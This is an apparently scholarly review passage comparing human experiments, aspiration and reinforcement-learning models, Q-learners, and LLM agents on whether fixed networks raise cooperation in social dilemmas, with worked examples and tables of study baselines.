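People respond more clearly to what their neighbours did. If they cooperated in the last round, they are more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours also cooperated. If they defected, they are unlikely to cooperate, and if anything slightly less likely when many neighbours cooperated. Grujić and colleagues called this moody conditional cooperation because the response depends on the player's own last action, or "mood". Conditional cooperation that doesn't depend on mood was already known from public goods experiments.

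In the first phase of the 2010 experiment, 125 of the 169 players were moody conditional cooperators, 41 defected always or mostly, and 3 cooperated always or mostly. In the last phase, the counts were 91, 69 and 9. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same three types on both of their networks. They also found that the payoff differences a player could see did not predict the player's next action.

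In 2015, Pieter van den Berg, Lucas Molleman and Franz Weissing sorted participants by whether they looked at what the majority did or at who was doing well. They then had each kind play a social dilemma among themselves. The groups that looked at success cooperated considerably less. So some people do use others' payoffs, and in a dilemma where defectors earn more, this leads them to defect.

The exploited cooperators at the corners of Nowak and May's clusters keep cooperating, but people in that position seem to stop. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) had people play on a grid with empty cells they could move into. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds because the people at their borders stopped putting up with being cheated.

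### Do people update by aspiration?

The 2015 paper that gives the proof for regular networks suggests that people in these experiments may be updating by aspiration, since network structure makes no difference in the experiments or under aspiration updating.

Moody conditional cooperation gives this idea more support than the missing network effect does. Players with many cooperating neighbours earn a lot, so under the aspiration rule cooperators keep cooperating and defectors keep defecting. The rule therefore produces both parts of the pattern, including the odd persistence of defectors, even if players have no wish to reciprocate.

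The shuffled groups of Traulsen and colleagues provide similar evidence. Players there had probably not met most of their next partners in the previous round, so they had little reason to reward or punish past behaviour. Yet Grujić and colleagues found the same moody pattern as in the fixed groups. Players reacting to their own payoffs would produce this pattern, but so would players using the last round to guess how cooperative the group is. The evidence is mixed, because in the 2010 experiment the pattern among cooperators reversed when the neighbours changed every round.

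Other details count against the standard rule. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, cooperators and defectors with no cooperating neighbours both earn exactly zero, so they should switch equally often if they share one aspiration level. Grujić and colleagues report that moody players usually continued to cooperate only when three or more neighbours had cooperated, so those with none stopped cooperating at least about half the time. Defectors with no cooperating neighbours seldom switched. The rule fits this behaviour only if cooperators have higher aspirations than defectors. In the theorem of Zhou and colleagues, cooperation would be the more common action if defectors had the higher aspirations.

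The game of Traulsen and colleagues allows a similar check. A cooperator among four cooperators earned €1.20, and a defector among four defectors earned €0.40. The cooperators should have been much more satisfied, but they switched 28 percent of the time and the defectors 25 percent. The 28 percent comes from only 45 decisions, so it is uncertain by about 7 percentage points. The cooperators may have been tempted by the €1.60 they could earn by defecting, which a rule based only on past payoffs leaves out.

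### How strongly people respond to payoffs

The theorem requires a small β, and the experiments do not establish how large β is for people. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi copying rule to their data and got β = 1.20 ± 0.25 for total payoffs in euros. They judged this too high for weak-selection results to always apply. Separate fits gave 0.67 for cooperators and 0.99 for defectors.

The simulations average payoffs over four neighbours, and on that scale a β of 1.20 becomes 4.8. Setting the cost of cooperating to 1 instead of €0.10 changes it to 0.48 and gives the earlier donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. In that game, for β between 0.1 and 1, even a population split into pairs differed from a well-mixed one by less than one percentage point. Any network effect among aspiring players with this β would therefore be too small to detect with 25 groups of 16 people.

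But they would also cooperate about 44 percent of the time. Grujić and colleagues think cooperation in this experiment was heading for the 20 percent they saw in their own. A β small enough to make the network irrelevant therefore does not explain the low cooperation, unless something besides the standard rule was pulling people towards defection.

Another problem with borrowing this β is that it measures how switching rises with the gap between a neighbour's payoff and the player's own. That gap widens when the neighbour earns more or when the player earns less. A player who ignored neighbours' payoffs and switched more often when their own was low would also produce a rising curve, so the fit cannot be used to distinguish copying from aspiration.

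### Other rules that predict no network effect

Even if people never responded to network structure, aspiration would be only one of several explanations. On any network, players who always choose the best reply defect in a strict prisoner's dilemma, and if players instead copy a random neighbour regardless of payoffs, the average share of cooperators stays the same.

A network may also fail to increase cooperation when people copy successful neighbours but make enough random choices. Grujić and colleagues fitted three rules to the data of Traulsen and colleagues: copying the best neighbour with some random choices, the Fermi rule with some random choices, and moody conditional cooperation. They simulated each rule on small and larger lattices, with fixed and shuffled neighbours. No rule gave more cooperation with fixed neighbours than with shuffled ones. A network effect appeared only when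 they removed the random choices from the rule of copying the best neighbour.

Networks barely raise cooperation among moody conditional cooperators, because neighbours' actions change a player's own choice too little for clustering to reinforce itself. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that the chance of cooperating after cooperation rises from 40 percent when no neighbour cooperated to 80 percent when all did, and that after defection it falls from 25 to 15 percent. Cooperation then settles at 32 percent in a well-mixed population, and at only 34 percent if players are as clustered as Rand and colleagues measured, 14 percentage points. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reaches the same conclusion from simulations that mix cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, in which cooperation was the same on very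 different networks and without a network.

*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the data of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues with another model, in which people weigh their own gain against doing what those around them do. The absence of a network effect therefore rules out little more than copying the best neighbour without mistakes.

### What the ring experiments imply for aspiration

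Rand and colleagues found gaps of roughly 11 and 18 points between fixed and shuffled neighbours, which count against the claim that people follow the standard aspiration rule at small β.

These results are not a problem for aspiration updating in general. Rand and colleagues point out that when b/c exceeds k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to cover a cooperator's costs, which might matter to people who want a satisfactory payoff rather than the highest one. For example, if players on a ring with b/c = 6 and k = 2 switch only after making a loss, defectors never switch, because they never lose anything, and cooperators switch only when both neighbours defect. If 65 percent cooperate at the start, placed at random, then on a fixed ring the isolated cooperators switch and cooperation stays at 57 percent. If neighbours are shuffled every round, every cooperator eventually meets two defectors,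 and cooperation falls below 1 percent within six rounds.

Real participants were far less rigid, since about 58 percent still cooperated late in the shuffled laboratory sessions. But the example shows that people who look only at their own payoffs can benefit from a fixed network under much the same condition as people who copy others. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* reports that learning models built on aspirations can also reproduce both the null results and the effect on the ring.

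The usual experiments cannot show whether people respond to their neighbours' actions or to their own payoffs, because when the payoffs are fixed, a player's action and number of cooperating neighbours determine exactly what the player earns. An experimenter could separate the two rules by adding a random bonus to some players' earnings in each round. The bonus would make players who update by aspiration more likely to repeat their last action, but conditional cooperators would ignore it.

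## Agents that learn or adjust their aspirations

The standard aspiration rule has no memory. After one bad round, a player that has cooperated with satisfactory payoffs for twenty rounds is as likely to switch as one that has just begun cooperating. The Bush–Mosteller model keeps the aspiration level but adds memory, because each outcome adjusts the player's probability of cooperating and these adjustments accumulate.

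### From switching to reinforcement

*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* gives each player a probability p of cooperating. After each round, the player averages its payoffs over its neighbours and turns the result into a stimulus,

s = tanh[β(payoff − α)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when the payoff matches the aspiration level α. The stimulus then changes p as follows.

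| Last action | New p if the payoff is at least α | New p if the payoff is below α |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | p + (1 − p)s | p + ps |
| Defected | p − ps | p − (1 − p)s |

For example, a player in a donation game with b = 6 and c = 1 has two neighbours, α = 1, β = 0.2 and p = 0.8. If the player and one neighbour cooperate, the player earns 6/2 − 1 = 2. The stimulus is tanh(0.2) = 0.20, and p rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.84. If the player cooperates but neither neighbour does, the player earns −1, the stimulus is −0.38, and p falls to 0.50. A second such round would lower p to 0.31.

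The stimulus s equals 1 minus twice the switching probability that the standard rule gives at intensity 2β. A payoff that would make a standard player switch with probability one half therefore leaves the learner's probability of cooperating unchanged. If β is infinitely large, s is either 1 or −1, and both rules become win-stay, lose-shift. At small β, a standard player cooperates about half the time, while a learner stays close to its initial probability of cooperating for a long time. The weak-selection theorem of Zhou and colleagues starts from players who choose at random, so it does not cover Bush–Mosteller learners.

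Like the standard rule, this one also produces the moody pattern seen in people.

### When a fixed ring helps

The paper simulates 100 of these learners on a ring with the settings above, and adds a 5 percent chance that a player does the opposite of what it intended. As in the experiment of Rand and colleagues, the neighbours either stay the same or change every round. With b/c = 6 and two neighbours each, cooperation was higher when the neighbours stayed the same. With b/c = 2, it was about the same in both cases.

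The stimuli for a player with two neighbours show what the benefit changes.

| Player's action | Cooperating neighbours | Stimulus, b = 6 | Stimulus, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Cooperates | 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Cooperates | 0 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Defects | 2 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Defects | 1 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Defects | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

With b = 2, a cooperator can earn at most 1, which equals its aspiration, so no outcome makes it more likely to cooperate again. With b = 6, one cooperating neighbour is enough to do so. On a fixed ring, two neighbours who both cooperate then make each other more likely to cooperate, and they meet again in the next round. A defector makes its neighbours less likely to cooperate and later earns less as a result. If positions change every round, agents may not meet the neighbours they influenced again.

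One cooperating neighbour satisfies a cooperator when b/k − c is larger than α. For b = 6 and α = 1, this holds when each player has two neighbours but not when each has four, which fits the paper's finding that the gain from fixed ties shrinks as players get more neighbours. Where the fixed ring raised cooperation, cooperators also tended to have more cooperating neighbours than defectors did. So cooperators cluster even though players don't copy each other, but more loosely than in Nowak and May's model.

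The paper tested four numbers of neighbours and a wide range of aspirations and error rates. At b/c = 6, the fixed ring helped cooperation in a fairly large part of that range. The paper tested only two values of b/c, too few to locate the threshold precisely. Its averages cover only the first 25 rounds, starting from p = 0.8, which suits a comparison with laboratory sessions but does not show what happens in the long run.

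### Slow learners and the long run

Long-run cooperation can be calculated when learning is so slow that each payoff barely changes p, a player's probability of cooperating. Luck in single rounds then averages out, and all players end up with nearly the same p. Neighbours' choices are as independent as strangers', so lasting ties lead to the same level of cooperation as changing ones. With b = 6, c = 1, α = 1, two neighbours and no mistakes, gains and losses in p balance at 32 percent cooperation, both on a fixed ring and when neighbours change every round.

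The fixed ring therefore helps only if players learn fast enough for neighbours to develop different habits, or if the experiment ends before those differences fade. The paper cites earlier simulations in which aspiration-based learning produced no network reciprocity, and slow learning may be one reason. In the paper's own runs at b = 6, a single round could reduce a player's p by more than a third.

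The aspiration level affects cooperation here, whereas it cancels out under the standard rule at small β. With an aspiration far above every payoff, slow learners would cooperate close to half the time instead of 32 percent. The number of partners also matters. In a very large well-mixed population with the same payoffs and α = 1, cooperation balances at 16 percent, half the level with two partners. A cooperator with two partners sometimes meets two other cooperators by chance and learns from it, while in the large population everyone faces the same average level of cooperation.

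### Aspirations that follow a player's own payoffs

People get used to what they earn. The model of Macy and Flache allows for this with a habituation rate h between 0 and 1:

new α = (1 − h) × old α + h × latest payoff.

An aspiration of this kind needs no information about neighbours, unlike one set by their average payoff.

Suppose h = 0.2 and the aspiration starts at 1 in the game with b = 6 and c = 1. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 5 each round, the aspiration has risen to 4.57. If one of the player's two neighbours now defects, the player's average payoff falls to 2, and a cooperator's p drops from 0.95 to 0.50. With a fixed aspiration of 1, the same payoff would have satisfied the player. Shi and colleagues saw cooperation collapse for this reason in their hybrid model.

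Habituation also makes players accept bad outcomes. After ten rounds among defectors, a player's aspiration has fallen to 0.11. If a defector with p = 0.05 then gets no payoff for another round, its p rises only to 0.07, so it still rarely cooperates. With a fixed aspiration of 1, p would have risen to 0.24.

The next table compares the long-run share of cooperators among slow learners when aspiration is fixed and when it has settled at the player's own average payoff.

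| Aspiration | Two partners, new every round | Very large well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 32% | 16% |
| Own average payoff | 37% | 0% |

In a large well-mixed population, cooperating always earns c less than defecting. A player that aspires to its own average payoff is therefore dissatisfied whenever it cooperates and satisfied whenever it defects, until it stops cooperating. With only two partners, payoffs vary so much from round to round that the player is sometimes dissatisfied after defecting and satisfied after cooperating. Simulations of such players on a sparse network would therefore show far more cooperation than in a well-mixed population, even if keeping the same partners had no effect, so a control with changing partners is especially important for these models.

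### Expectations in place of an aspiration

Most recent work on learning agents uses Q-learning. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe the Bush–Mosteller model as an early form of reinforcement learning and Q-learning as the more influential one. A Q-learner keeps a table with a value Q for each action in each state, where a state is whatever the agent knows when it chooses. It usually takes the action with the highest value and, with a small probability ε, tries one at random. After each round it updates the value of what it did:

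new Q = old Q + λ[payoff + γ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q].

The learning rate λ sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count.

If γ = 0 and there is only one state, the Q-learning update is the habituation formula with λ in place of h, and each action has its own running average of past payoffs. In that sense a Q-learner, like a player with an adjusting aspiration, compares its payoff with an expectation built from its own experience and needs no information about what others earn.

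The comparison affects behaviour differently. An aspiring player judges whether its payoff is good enough, while a Q-learner favours the action with the higher estimated value. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player among steady cooperators earns 2 from cooperating, which satisfies any aspiration below 2. A Q-learner in the same position occasionally tries defection and earns 3. With λ = 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the estimated value of defection exceeds that of cooperation after eleven trials of defection, and the learner defects even though cooperation still earns 2. Q-learning is innovative and relies on a player's own payoffs, but it maximises instead of satisficing, so it is related to aspiration dynamics but not an example of them.

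In some cases a Q-learner arrives at an aspiration rule by itself. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived conditions under which cooperation is stable among Q-learners. When two of them play the donation game repeatedly and remember both players' last moves, the aspiration rule win-stay, lose-shift is stable if the discount factor γ exceeds c/(b − c). A player that defects against a cooperator gains c immediately but loses b − c in the next round, when both defect before returning to cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, the next round's payoff must therefore count more than half as much as the current one. In simulations with b = 5 and c = 1, learners that began as defectors moved to win-stay, lose-shift.

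When agents have no memory, defection is the only stable best response in the donation game. Geng and colleagues found that two similar learners with optimistic starting values could still keep cooperating most of the time, but only because they tried defection too rarely to value it correctly. This cooperation disappears when ε exceeds 1 − √(c/b), which is about 42 percent for b = 3 and c = 1.

### Q-learners that see only themselves

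*Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) simulates Q-learners that play the weak prisoner's dilemma on a 100 by 100 lattice and update one at a time. Each agent knows only its own last action and its payoff. On a full lattice, cooperation is low but survives at every temptation T between 1 and 2, whereas cooperators soon go extinct at high T when agents instead copy others by the Fermi rule.

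Mangold and colleagues explain that when everyone defects, nobody earns anything, so the agents have no reason to prefer defection. As with myopic best response, this would not work in the donation game, where a cooperator loses c against a defector.

Mangold and colleagues then removed agents from the lattice, and cooperation rose as the lattice emptied. When only a tenth of the sites are occupied, about 66 percent of agents have no neighbour. These isolated agents earn nothing whatever they do and choose at random, which pushes the share of cooperators towards one half. The gain comes from agents who are not playing, so it is not evidence that sparse networks help cooperation. The study did not include a well-mixed population or one with changing partners.

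### Q-learners that see their neighbours

An agent that can see its neighbours' actions can learn to respond to them, which pure aspiration updating rules out. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026), each agent's state is its number of cooperating neighbours. The agents play Wu and Rong's donation game, with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, on a lattice of 2,500 sites, and all act and learn at the same time.

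Ku and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 and found the most cooperation with three. On scale-free networks, agents with four neighbours cooperated most. The hubs hardly cooperated at all, the opposite of what usually happens when agents copy each other. The agents became conditional cooperators, more willing to cooperate when more of their neighbours did. Even with three neighbours, spells of cooperation averaged about 6 rounds and spells of defection about 15.

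Their explanation is that agents with one neighbour have too little information, while agents with many neighbours have too many states to learn. There may be another reason why one neighbour is too few. Each agent picked its neighbours at random from the nearest sites. If agents choose independently, an agent's neighbour also watches that agent only a quarter of the time when each has one neighbour, and three quarters of the time when each has three. An agent gains nothing from cooperating with a neighbour that does not react to it.

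Ku and colleagues report no obvious clusters, and an approximation that ignores the lattice reproduces the peak. This is good evidence that the peak does not depend on classical network reciprocity. But the approximation uses the agents' willingness to cooperate from the lattice simulations, so it does not predict what a well-mixed population would learn. Cooperation also required patient agents and practically vanished at γ = 0.7 or below.

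Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, come closer to a well-mixed baseline. They simulated 32 agents on 100 graphs of each of three types. Each agent used a neural network to estimate Q-values, played single games with randomly chosen neighbours at b/c = 5, and saw only its opponent's previous action. On random graphs, the chance of a link between two agents ranged from 10 to 100 percent, and at 100 percent the population is well-mixed. Most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that chance exceeded 20 percent.

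Son and colleagues attribute this to repeated encounters. An agent with few neighbours often meets the same ones again, so it learns to cooperate with a neighbour that retaliates against defection. An agent with many neighbours meets a different strategy nearly every time, which has much the same effect as caring less about the future. The mechanism is direct reciprocity, which would also work for an isolated pair.

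They also rewired some links at random while keeping the total number constant, which shortened the paths between agents and increased mutual defection. They conclude that defection spreads faster along short paths. But rewiring also breaks up groups of neighbours who are linked to one another, so these runs cannot show which of the two changes increased defection.

When agents on a complete graph could choose their partners, mutual cooperation was common. It fell below 30 percent when agents could recognise individuals but saw only one past action, because defectors learned to seek out and exploit particular cooperators. When agents saw five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation recovered to above 50 percent.

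Geng and colleagues also present a result on networks. Their agents play public goods games in groups of k, and each group's pot is multiplied by r_A in good times and by r_B in bad times. Each defector makes bad times more likely, and only full cooperation brings back the good times. Cooperating in both conditions is stable if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B).

With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ close to 1, the limit on group size is about 4.4, so groups of up to four can sustain cooperation. The formula includes group size but not the pattern of links between groups. The number of groups per agent affected only how fast the agents learned. Sparser networks gave them fewer games between updates, and the resulting random swings helped them escape defection sooner. If the payoffs never change, defection is the only stable outcome on any network.

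In a coordination game, the same random swings favour cooperation when R + S > T + P. Zhou and colleagues' theorem has the same condition, but here it applies to learners that rarely explore.

### Language models on networks

Researchers have begun to use language models as players. These agents follow no explicit update rule. In each round, the model receives a text description of the game and recent events and returns an action.

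Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the large human experiment of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues with LLM agents, using the same payoffs, two networks and reshuffled controls. Each agent saw its neighbours' last actions and payoffs, and the prompt named the actions by colour to make the model less likely to recognise the game. The nine open-weight models cooperated at very different rates on the lattice. For the main comparison, the researchers chose Llama 4, the model closest to the human data.

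| Network | People, fixed | People, reshuffled | Llama 4, fixed | Llama 4, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |

With fixed neighbours, cooperation among the model's agents was 5 points higher on the lattice and 5 points lower on the uneven network. The main results come from one run of each version, so gaps of this size in opposite directions give little support for a network effect. Among people, the gaps of about 8 points are hard to interpret because the reshuffled rounds came last.

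On the lattice, individual cooperation rates varied more than twice as much among people as among the agents. After defecting, the agents' response to their neighbours had the opposite slope to people's. Matching people's average cooperation level is therefore weak evidence about the rule they follow, and choosing the best of nine models made such a match more likely.

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, gave 50 agents personality types and let each choose a separate action for every neighbour, knowing their shared history. Cooperation was highest on a regular network with four neighbours each, and it fell as Qiu rewired more links at random. Changing the personalities of the few best-connected agents on a scale-free network raised cooperation from 28 to 67 percent. Personality also had a large effect in games between pairs, where agents with "feeling" types cooperated 76 percent of the time and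 those with "thinking" types 22 percent.

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), the network determines only who can see whose past actions. All ten agents play in one group, so the interaction is well-mixed. Each agent always sees its own history and a summary of the last group result. In the public goods game, the group earned the most when agents saw only this information, the condition closest to aspiration updating. Extra links made agents respond more to one another, and free-riding spread.

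With the number of links fixed at 40, two tight communities joined by a bridge were the worst arrangement in the dilemmas, and well-mixed observation was safer. Ilami and Heydari present this as a reversal of network reciprocity. The result gives reason for caution about letting agents watch a closed circle of peers, but it does not test network reciprocity in the usual sense, because no agent was protected from playing with defectors.

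### Which of these studies have a baseline

Only two of the eight studies of learning agents on networks compare fixed neighbours with reshuffled ones.

| Study | What an agent knows besides its own payoff | What the network is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* | Nothing | The same ring, reshuffled every round |
| Mangold and colleagues | Its own last action | Emptier lattices |
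| Ku and colleagues | Neighbours' actions | Other numbers of neighbours |
| Son and colleagues | Opponent's last action | Denser graphs, up to a complete one |
| Geng and colleagues, public goods game | Whether times are good or bad | Other group sizes and numbers of groups |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Neighbours' actions and payoffs | The same networks, reshuffled every round |
| Qiu | History with each neighbour, and neighbours' actions | Other fixed networks |
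| Ilami and Heydari | Group result, and some agents' past actions | Other patterns of observation |

The reshuffled ring is the only such control for agents that know only their own payoffs and actions. Son and colleagues' complete graphs do provide a well-mixed baseline, but moving from a sparse graph to a complete one changes both the number of partners and the length of each relationship at once. For agents that remember their partners or see their neighbours' actions, a longer relationship can sustain cooperation through retaliation alone. A control for these agents would need isolated pairs as well as reshuffled neighbours, to separate the network's contribution from what two agents could achieve alone.
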